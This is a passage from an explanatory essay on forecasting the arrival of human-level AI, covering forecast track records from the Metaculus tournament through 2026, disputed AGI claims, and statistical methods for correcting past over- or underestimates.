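Open Philanthropy commissioned a more systematic test in 2019. Users of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, answered 111 questions about AI progress, with prize money for accuracy. The outcomes were due between six months and more than six years later. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Javier Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

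Each forecast spread probability over a range of possible values, such as scores on a benchmark. For each question, Prieto calculated how much of that probability lay below the true value, reversing the scale when a lower number meant faster progress. These shares should fall evenly between 0 and 100% if forecasters have no bias, and bunch towards 100% if they underestimate progress. Across all the questions, the shares were spread evenly enough that he found no evidence of bias.

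But errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, although that could easily be due to chance.

Prieto doubts that the questions can show that AI does well on tests but disappoints in the real world. Most of the questions about computing power concerned a list of the fastest supercomputers, which mainly run numerical simulations, and some of which lack the graphics chips that AI developers use. The number of papers published in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or very soon after it.

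The forecasts were only slightly better than chance. About 70% of them beat one that spread its probability evenly over the whole range. Their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus, and scores were no better for questions with more forecasters or nearer dates. When the median forecast was too optimistic, the outcome usually fell far short of it, in the bottom tenth of the predicted range.

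Metaculus users also do worse on yes-or-no questions about AI than on those about other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions that compared the users' forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, the formula Davidson started from. The users beat the rule by 1.25 points overall but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI.

### Benchmarks and use since 2025

Todd has scored more recent forecasts, including his own for a Forecasting Research Institute panel. The institute regularly questions experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI.

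| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
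| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect |

Todd greatly underestimated progress on the first two rows, even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel. In 2026, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

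Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast a rate between the old and new ones, but the faster rate continued. He also misread low benchmark scores. The same amount of progress may raise a score from 2% to 4% and later from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees the first change and expects another two points will guess far too low.

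The forecasters' misses provide less independent evidence than the table suggests. If a single speed-up in 2024 caused most of them, they are closer to one mistake counted several times. The table also covers only about eighteen months.

The contrast between benchmarks and real-world effects is less clear-cut here than in the tournament, because forecasters also underestimated revenue, which measures use since customers pay for what they find helpful. They were right about GDP and jobs. A company can earn a lot from AI while the economy hardly changes, because $100 billion is a small part of world output.

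The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than a thousand researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, though mathematicians may need several years to confirm the solution. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

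### Forecasts that were too fast

Company leaders often erred in the other direction, as they did with the 2020 deadline for self-driving cars.

By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as misses, all of which expected progress too soon. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei expected it to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce. The one success was a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, so its 20% success rate can't be compared with the record of a panel that answers every question it is given.

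Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He thinks anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done fairly well.

The most detailed forecast of rapid progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In it, AI takes over programming at the leading company during 2027 and improves itself until it far surpasses people. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of predicted progress takes about eighteen months. By July 2026, newer data suggested a pace of about 75%.

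The scenario's individual predictions varied more widely in accuracy than the overall figure suggests. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

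The figure also depends on how the graders average. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped their predictions by category, but the average over individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. They also had to choose which forecast to use for the length of programming tasks AI could complete. Progress was 66% as fast as in their published curve, which contained an error, and 104% as fast as in a trajectory from the model behind it. They published the spreadsheet, so readers can recalculate the figure with different choices.

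Todd points out that *AI 2027* described the single most likely course of events. The date in such a scenario can differ from its writers' median forecast. If a forecaster thinks AGI will most likely take two years but could well take twenty, her median will be later than her most likely date. Slower progress than the scenario described therefore doesn't by itself show that its writers' probabilities were bad.

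### Dates that keep moving

Nobody can grade a forecast of HLMI until HLMI arrives, but anyone can check whether the forecast is stable. Metaculus has a question about when "weakly general AI" will arrive, meaning a system that passes a Turing test and a college entrance exam, interprets ambiguous sentences and plays video games. According to Alexander, the predicted date began at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, and then drifted back up by about fifteen years. It dropped again in April 2022, after a Google paper that mostly confirmed what forecasters already suspected. It moved later between 2025 and 2026, and in July 2026 it was August 2028.

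Forecasters should change their predicted dates when new evidence arrives, so a revision doesn't necessarily mean the earlier forecast was a mistake. But when a date moves twenty years earlier, fifteen years later and then earlier again with little new evidence, at least some of those estimates must have been poor.

Forecasts based on explicit models were only somewhat steadier. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the brain and when someone would be willing to pay for it. Her median estimate was 2052. Two years later she moved it to 2040, partly because GPT models had impressed her and partly because she had overestimated the cost of computing.

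The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. After publishing *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo came to expect full automation of programming in late 2029. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved his forecast to mid-2028, mainly because AI was completing longer programming tasks than they had expected. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded a serious weakness in forecasting from task length. They didn't know how long a task AI must be able to complete before a company could do without its programmers, or whether any length would be enough.

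In November the group revised its forecasts much further. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had investigated Anthropic from the inside. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given less than a 4% chance of that much speed-up by November.

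They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Several of their methods point to 2027 or 2028, but they are not independent. Some start from METR's estimate, and others from what employees and companies report about their own productivity. One keeps only the runs of the group's earlier model that match METR's estimate. Because that model gave the estimate a very low probability, the remaining runs come from a part of the model that has already proved unreliable, or at least surprising.

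The blogger Zvi was less surprised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. He too expects very rapid progress, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Real work inside the laboratories

METR measures AI by the length of task it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasts extending METR's trend greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work because a computer has to be able to mark the answers, and Naam thinks the forecasts inherit this bias.

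OpenAI's own data support Naam on how capable AI is now. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's tasks, AI had reached 80% success by April on those that would take a person three hours. The two figures come from different tasks and different ways of estimating human time, but they differ in the direction Naam predicts.

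The same data support Naam's case less well on the rate of progress. In March the agents had completed only 23% of those tasks, so their success rate doubled in seven months. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Naam replies that the length of task agents can complete with 80% success, a rate closer to what an employer needs, grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

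The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. The weaker ability may hold up a research project that needs both, so a rising average can be a poor guide to when AI will no longer need people.

### What forecasters expect now

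Forecasts for human-level machines still differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | When the forecast was made | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that outperforms the top 10% of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
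| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | The full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2026 | 2028–29 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| *State of AI Report* | Not defined | October 2026 | 2027 |

AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it almost two years earlier, before most of the progress that Todd describes. Their median forecast was 2042, five years earlier than in the previous survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), notes that the median had already fallen by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. In 2023 the researchers still did not expect all occupations to be fully automated until 2116, although that was 48 years earlier than their 2022 forecast.

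The institute's experts gave 2050 as their date for AGI on the assumption that it arrives this century, which they considered 80% likely. Together, these estimates imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so AGI would become more likely than not only after that date.

Forecasters used to postpone AGI by about a year every year, but Demis Hassabis, Google's AI chief, has been moving his date earlier. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) lists his forecasts as five to ten years in December 2025, about 2030 in May 2026, and 2028 or 2029 in October. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) adds that other outlets quote different figures for his earlier forecasts, so exactly how they changed is uncertain. He also proposes an unusually demanding test for AGI, in which an AI trained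 only on what people knew in 1911 would have to discover general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027". Its writers grade their predictions every year, and of the previous year's ten they counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that they will have trouble grading this one because it doesn't define AGI. When 2027 ends, optimists could call it a success and sceptics a failure even if they agree on the facts.

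### Has it already arrived?

Some people think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era" and said that he personally thought AGI was here. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that it had arrived. In November Musk went further and announced that superintelligence had arrived, after an Anthropic researcher said that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

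Brockman, Huang and Musk offered no test for their claims. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang defined AGI, and Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) stresses that OpenAI never officially declared that it had built it. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk did not name the system he meant.

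Their case is still stronger than it would have been a year earlier. AI has solved nearly all of FrontierMath, a set of problems that most people could not even start. Astra also did well on ARC-AGI-3, which was meant to test learning on the spot instead of stored knowledge. The test puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal.

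Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software that connected it to the test. The lower score comes from a standard set-up that treats every company's models alike, so it is the better one for comparing models. The higher score comes from a set-up that preserves Astra's reasoning from one step to the next. One reason to prefer it as a measure of what Astra can do is that we wouldn't test a person by making her forget her thoughts after every move. But a person brings her own memory to a new task, whereas Astra needed software to preserve its reasoning.

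Ethan Mollick makes a careful version of the optimists' case in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He asked Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard into a game console, and it worked out how to control the lights and wrote six games. He knew of no public instructions for doing this. He concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, because in many tasks it is excellent at some parts and well below human ability at others. He admits that his definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

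Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, rejects the optimists' claims. He replied to Musk that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, and that robots can't match an untrained eight-year-old. LeCun has long argued that language models will never reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of how the world works and cannot plan. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another critic of the methods behind these models, also denies that Astra is AGI. He had earlier called Eric Schmidt's forecast about AI and mathematics "pure fantasy." That forecast now looks roughly right, but this doesn't show that Marcus is wrong about general intelligence.

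LeCun's examples count against AGI only if AGI has to act in the physical world. They show that machines can't do every task better than people, which is the standard AI Impacts asks about, but they are irrelevant to the institute's definition, which covers only non-physical work. That definition is still demanding because it compares AI with the best professionals.

HLMI, which only has to match a typical person, is the hardest case to judge. OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the research tasks that take two to four hours, but a typical person would fail at nearly all of them. But a typical office worker remembers last month's decisions, learns from her mistakes and can manage a project for a year. Hassabis lists continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the abilities AI still lacks. Much ordinary work depends on these abilities, so the evidence that AI can do most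 ordinary work is still incomplete, even though AI now surpasses nearly everyone at many of the hardest parts of that work.

Researchers also disagree. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 of them about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for, at least as well as a well-educated person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% said such a system already exists and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample is small, and people with strong opinions may have been more willing to answer.

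### What is left of the claim of impossibility?

Anyone who thinks Astra or Fable is HLMI must also think HLMI is possible in every sense, because it exists. For everyone else, the answer depends on what they mean by "impossible".

The new results hardly affect the claim that HLMI contradicts logic or physics, because Penrose's argument is compatible with any benchmark score, and Landgrebe and Smith already discount such scores.

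The claim that HLMI would need more computation than any machine could perform has become harder to defend. AI systems now do expert-level mathematics and programming on computers that AI companies already own. A sceptic would have to argue that remembering a project or learning a new job takes vastly more computation than mathematics or programming, even though human brains can do both.

Recent progress bears most directly on claims about which methods can work. Critics of learning from data named many things it would not achieve, and it has since achieved several. It may still fall short of HLMI. In the Cybernews survey, 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, but only 4%, or about four people, said nobody can build it, so most of those who doubt the present methods evidently expect somebody to find better ones.

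People might also be able to build HLMI and decide not to. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, and the forecasters are calling for a pause because they think companies are not ready to control such a system. If governments imposed a pause and kept renewing it, a forecast of HLMI by 2030 would fail even if its technical reasoning was correct.

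## How should a forecaster correct for past overoptimism?

Muehlhauser studied old AI forecasts partly to find out whether people should adjust their own. He had heard the argument that people have repeatedly overhyped AI, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. A forecaster who accepts this argument still has to decide whether to predict a later date, be less confident in her current one, or rely more on base rates. These corrections can lead to very different forecasts because each assumes that past forecasters made a different kind of mistake.

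### Moving the date

The simplest correction is to work out how much later than forecast past events happened, on average, and add that delay to the new forecast. This makes sense if forecasters' error is consistent and measurable. Nobody can measure the error for HLMI yet, because HLMI hasn't indisputably arrived, so a forecaster has to estimate it from forecasts about narrower tasks.

Suppose a forecaster expects HLMI in sixteen years. Simon expected a computer chess champion in ten years and it took forty, so she could add thirty years and get 46, or multiply by four and get 64. But Bostrom expected programs to need about ten years to beat the best Go players, and they needed two. Based on that error, she could subtract eight years and get eight, or divide by five and get about three. Her answer depends almost entirely on which precedent she picks and whether she adjusts by the difference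 or the ratio.

More cases would help a forecaster estimate the correction, but Muehlhauser warns against drawing strong conclusions from the published forecasts of HLMI. There are few of them, and most came from a few circles of people, so their average error would mostly reflect how those people forecast.

A forecaster may also have already corrected for past overoptimism. Muehlhauser found that most AI researchers had become wary of optimistic dates by the mid-1970s. If a researcher has already added twenty years because Simon's predictions failed, a reader who adds another twenty is correcting for the same mistake a second time.

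Moving the date works best when a forecaster makes many similar short-term forecasts and usually misses by about the same proportion. Todd corrects company leaders' six-month promises in this way. Using the same multiplier on a forecast for 2050 would be rash.

### Widening the range

A forecaster could instead keep her predicted date but give it less confidence. This assumes that she has been overconfident, but not that her predictions tend to be too early or too late.

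People often treat this as a sceptical correction, but it also makes early arrival more likely. Suppose her middle estimate is sixteen years, and she gives HLMI an 8% chance of arriving within eight years and an 8% chance of taking more than 32. If she doubles the spread of her forecast, both chances rise to about 24%. (This assumes that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, so that she is as likely to be wrong by a factor of two in one direction as in the other.)

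In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander criticises people who notice that a forecast could be wrong and conclude that they can go on expecting nothing unusual. He calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy.

Even in the middle of the period that people now remember for its optimism, forecasters had reason to expect errors in both directions. Shannon wrote in 1963 that prophecies are usually "far too conservative" because people tend to extend the past in a straight line, whereas science and technology tend to grow exponentially.

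Widening a forecast's range does not correct a steady bias, because the middle of the range stays where it was. A range can also become too wide to plan with, like McCarthy's "five to 500 years", which was very unlikely to be wrong.

### Mixing the forecast with a base rate

Another option is to give the forecaster less weight and a base rate more. Suppose he says that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within sixteen years, while a base-rate model gives 4%, the figure Davidson got by counting calendar years. If a reader puts weight w on the forecaster and the rest on the model, her estimate is

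w × 50% + (1 − w) × 4%

With equal weights, this is 27%. The middle column of the table shows the result for other weights.

| Weight on the forecaster | Estimate if he says 50% | Estimate if she first corrects his 50% to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 38.5% | 57.3% |
| 50% | 27% | 39.5% |
| 25% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| 10% | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 0% | 4% | 4% |

Even if she ignores him completely, her estimate falls only to 4%. To go lower, she would need other evidence against HLMI, because an unreliable source's claim is not evidence that the claim is false.

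The last column is for a forecaster who has recently expected progress to be slower than it was. Suppose events in AI have lately taken half as long as he predicted. The next 16 years should then bring as much progress as he expects in 32. If he gives each 16-year period a 50% chance of success, two such periods give 75%. With equal weights, the reader's estimate therefore rises from 27% to 39.5%.

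However, his errors are also a reason to trust him less, whichever direction they were in. If she cuts his weight from 50% to 25% because of them, her estimate becomes 21.8%, which is lower than the 27% she started with. Correcting for his slowness raises her estimate only if she still gives him at least about a third of the weight.

A missed date should reduce the weight given to a confident forecaster much more than the weight given to a hesitant one. Suppose someone starts with equal weights on the forecaster and the model, and HLMI does not arrive within the sixteen years. The forecaster had given that outcome a 50% chance, and the model's figure was 96%. By Bayes' theorem, the forecaster's weight falls from 50% to 0.50/(0.50 + 0.96), or 34%. If he had been 90% sure that HLMI would arrive in time, it would fall to about 9%. Most of the pioneers never said how confident they were.

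This method counts the base rate twice if the forecaster already took it into account. The result also depends on the type of average. Averaging the probabilities with equal weights makes sense if the forecaster and the model seem equally likely to have the right picture of the world. If they seem to be two imperfect readings of the same evidence, averaging their odds might make more sense. The odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 24, and their geometric mean is about 1 to 4.9, which gives 17% instead of 27%.

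The base rate can also be wrong. Davidson's assumptions allowed anything from 1% to 18%. Across that range, a reader's estimate varies only from 25.5% to 34% if she weights the forecaster and the base rate equally, but from 5.9% to 21.2% if she gives the forecaster just 10% of the weight. A reader who distrusts forecasters this much is relying heavily on somebody's choice of reference classes, which she should distrust at least as much.

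### Which forecasts deserve more weight?

A forecaster's record on one kind of prediction may not carry over to another. Someone who predicts test scores well may be poor at predicting inventions, and an expert may be reliable about next year but not about 2050. Armstrong and colleagues therefore sort predictions by what they claim and by how the forecaster arrived at them. Some claims give a date for HLMI. Others are conditional, such as "If someone scans a brain and simulates it, the result will be intelligent", and a person can be right about that without knowing when anyone will do it. The method might be a model of causes, a trend, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument or just the forecaster's judgement.

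They base much of their advice on research into when experts judge well. Experts do better when they perform the same task repeatedly, find out quickly whether they were right, and can break the problem into parts. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts HLMI in thirty years makes that prediction only a few times in her life and may not live to find out whether she was right.

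A forecaster can break a prediction into parts even though she can't speed up the feedback on it. Armstrong and colleagues advise doing this, stating the assumptions behind each part, and using an explicit model instead of bare judgement. They also advise forecasters to be less certain. Writing down a hidden assumption usually increases uncertainty by itself, because the model doesn't cover futures in which the assumption is false.

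They suggest testing forecasts that extend a historical pattern by asking whether the pattern would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. Hanson predicted another great economic transformation from the timing of earlier ones, such as farming and industry. But the industrial revolution could easily have started much earlier or later, for example if Europe had had little coal, and the pattern would have given a different date. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, passes the test more easily, because it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped it.

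They also distinguish progress that takes hard work from progress that takes a new idea, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Engineers can often estimate how long hard work will take, but nobody knows how to predict when a new idea will come. Recent results suggest that AI systems can now produce mathematical ideas when companies give them more computing power. If so, the distinction is less clear than it was in 2014.

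Kurzweil's record shows why it helps to separate a forecaster's method from his judgement. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions he published in 1999 for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers assess them, counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the 531 assessments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest could not be classified. The researchers considered this impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. But a review that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model of exponential trends in computing deserved more attention than his personal judgement, since he evidently did not learn much from his mistakes.

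Kurzweil's success rate on his predictions for 2009 is a poor guide to his best-known forecast, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. He made the 2009 predictions ten years in advance, and they were largely about computing products and how people would use them. Passing the Turing test is much closer to general intelligence, and he forecast it thirty years in advance.

The evidence for preferring models is also weaker than the advice suggests. Armstrong and colleagues examined only five famous AI predictions in detail, and they borrowed from other fields the general finding that simple models often outperform experts. A reader also can't keep dividing forecasters into finer groups. If she looks only at ten-year forecasts about robots by people who used trends, she may be left with two or three cases, and their accuracy would mostly reflect luck.

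### Why few long forecasts have a score

Forecasts from outside AI might provide the missing cases. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead to learn how accurate they usually are. He learned very little because most of these forecasts can't be properly scored.

Some past forecasts were clear, such as a 1980 prediction that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. Others were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 prediction that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests and nothing else, or if it played chess better than people.

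Even precise forecasts rarely came with a probability. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if she gave each prediction a 50% chance, but overconfident if she gave each one 90%. It is also hard to judge a forecaster's skill without knowing how a simple method would have done on the same questions, because anyone can build a good record from easy predictions, such as that the population will grow.

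The best studies of forecasting avoid most of these problems, but they mainly cover shorter periods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts about political and economic events up to 25 years ahead. When he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts of three to five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had assumed from hearing about the result. In Tetlock's later tournaments, most questions looked one to six months ahead.

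There is no reliable average error for thirty-year forecasts, so neither optimists nor sceptics can use one to correct their own. Muehlhauser's answer was to keep making long-range forecasts, with clear wording and probabilities, so that people will eventually have a record worth studying.

### Separating "ever" from "when"

A single date also combines two questions, whether people will ever build HLMI and, if so, how soon. Past failures affect these questions differently. The chance of HLMI by a given year is the chance that it ever arrives, multiplied by the chance that it arrives by that year if it ever does.

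Suppose two people each give HLMI a 27% chance of arriving within sixteen years. The first thinks it has a 30% chance of ever being built, and a 90% chance of arriving within sixteen years if it is. The second thinks it has a 95% chance of ever being built, but only a 28% chance of arriving that soon if it is. They agree about the next sixteen years, but the first gives HLMI at most a 30% chance by 2100, while the second may think it very likely by then.

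They should also respond differently if the sixteen years pass without HLMI. The first person's probability that it will ever arrive falls from 30% to about 4%, because she expected it to come soon if it came at all. The second person's falls only from 95% to about 93%. Asking for both numbers therefore makes it possible to tell whether a missed date should make HLMI seem less likely ever to arrive or just further away.

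The disadvantage is that nobody can test the first number by waiting unless HLMI arrives, so a forecaster can say 95% all her life without having to defend it. She also has to say whether her estimate that HLMI will "ever" arrive includes the chance that war or a permanent ban prevents it.

### Ten steps to less than 1%

Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer made a case for much heavier discounting in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023). They broke the prediction into parts, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend. Their demanding target required AI that could do nearly any human task, including physical work, for about $25 an hour. Superhuman AI that cost too much would not count, and neither would cheap AI with large gaps in its abilities.

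"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists about ten things that must all happen by 2043 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. It gives a 60% chance to the necessary algorithms, 40% to a way for AI to learn tasks fast enough, 16% to running costs falling below $25 an hour, and 46% to companies making enough chips and electricity. These four multiply to 1.8%. Another technical step brings the total to about 1%, and a 38% chance that no social or political disruption derails the project reduces it to 0.4%.

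Past overoptimism is one of their reasons for the 60%. In discussion of the paper, they cited AI scientists' long record of overconfidence about the pace of progress, but added that other people had been overconfident about what machines would not achieve. They also pointed out that twenty years is a short time and that problems easier than AGI were taking longer.

When a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of many steps, being slightly too pessimistic about each one makes the final estimate far too pessimistic. Ten steps with a 58% chance each give 0.4%, but ten at 80% give 11% and ten at 90% give 35%.

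The main objection is that the argument requires too many conditions to hold at once. One critic compared it to adding five quantities, each as likely to be above its average as below it. The total has a 50% chance of being above average, but someone who requires all five to be above average will calculate 1/2^5, or about 3%, because she forgets that a very high value for one can make up for a low value for another. Similarly, much more efficient algorithms could compensate for expensive chips. The critic later acknowledged that the paper considers such algorithms when estimating costs, but still did not see the purpose of the earlier percentages.

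Another objection to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* is that the steps tend to happen together. If running costs fell below $25 an hour, for example, companies would have good reason to build many more chip factories. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer agreed, and said this was why they had used conditional probabilities. Their 46% estimate for chips would have been much lower if they had not assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded.

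That is a good answer to the second objection if they adjusted enough, but people often don't. Nate Silver once divided Donald Trump's path to the presidential nomination into stages to argue that Trump was unlikely to win. But a candidate who has survived the first few stages has shown that he is stronger than the forecaster thought, so he will probably survive the rest. Conditional probabilities are a weaker answer to the first objection, because they can't help if a step was never necessary.

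Critics also objected to the 38%, arguing that if the technical steps took until nearly 2043, a disruption would have little time to derail anything. But even with no risk of disruption, the total would rise only to about 1%, so the dispute is mostly about the technical steps.

Good forecasters often divide a prediction into steps, which is useful but can mislead if they list only the ways to fail. Two independent steps that must both succeed, each with a 30% chance, give a 9% chance of success, while two independent routes with the same odds, either of which is enough, give 51%. Yudkowsky expected AI before 2050 partly because he saw more than one route to it. He thought that either existing methods would succeed quickly or people would find better ones in the meantime.

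### Correcting too far

A correction for overoptimism is itself a forecast and can be wrong. Cotra's 2020 report is a good example because she explained her adjustments. She estimated when transformative AI would arrive, meaning software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her estimate depended partly on how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a given result.

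She started from the image-recognition study that Davidson also used, which implied an improvement of about 68% a year. She thought this was probably too fast for transformative AI, because researchers could aim directly at a narrow test, whereas a transformative system might require separate progress in vision, language and movement. Her reasons were sensible, and she said many readers would want to change her numbers.

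According to Alexander, her model assumed roughly 30% improvement a year, but later data from Epoch AI put it at about 200%. Researchers had already made most of the easy improvements on the image task, while frontier systems still had plenty of room to improve. The original 68% would also have been too low, but her caution made the error larger.

Most of her other estimates were good, including how much companies would be willing to spend. But together the errors led to a projection that the effective computation available for training would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. A system that needed a trillion times the computation available in 2020 would take about 22 years to reach at the first rate and about 12 at the second. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's later version of the model, its median date moved from 2043 to 2030. The change shows how much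 one cautious assumption can matter, though it doesn't prove that 2030 is right.

A wider range would have improved Cotra's forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had complained that she used single values where she should have used a spread of possible ones. As a result, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

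### Did Open Philanthropy expect AI too late?

In 2025 Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned Cotra's report, of being badly wrong about when advanced AI would arrive and of allocating money on the basis of that error. He made the same complaint about effective altruists in Oxford, part of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and careers. In his view, they promoted a median forecast of around 2050 at the expense of better-founded beliefs, and people inside Open Philanthropy who disagreed usually wanted even later dates. He also complained that when Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays challenging its views, the winners all argued for later dates or lower risks.

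The organisation's defenders reply that a median poorly summarises what it believed. Cotra's report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, as Alexander notes in his earlier essay on the report, *Biological Anchors*. One defender had the impression that most of the organisation's AI safety spending was aimed at scenarios where transformative AI arrives in less than thirty years, partly because staff thought their money could do more good there.

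They also point out that other forecasters did worse. Cotra expected companies to spend a billion dollars on training a single system by 2025. In 2022, superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost only $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Yudkowsky guessed in December 2022 that AGI would take surprisingly long to arrive, though he had also made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030.

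Yudkowsky is not persuaded by the 2020 forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI within eleven years. He compares it to an expert on a sinking ship interrupting a call to the lifeboats to announce a 10% chance of serious flooding within the next week. The comparison assumes that the danger was already obvious to everyone, but most people in 2020 would have made a much less alarming forecast.

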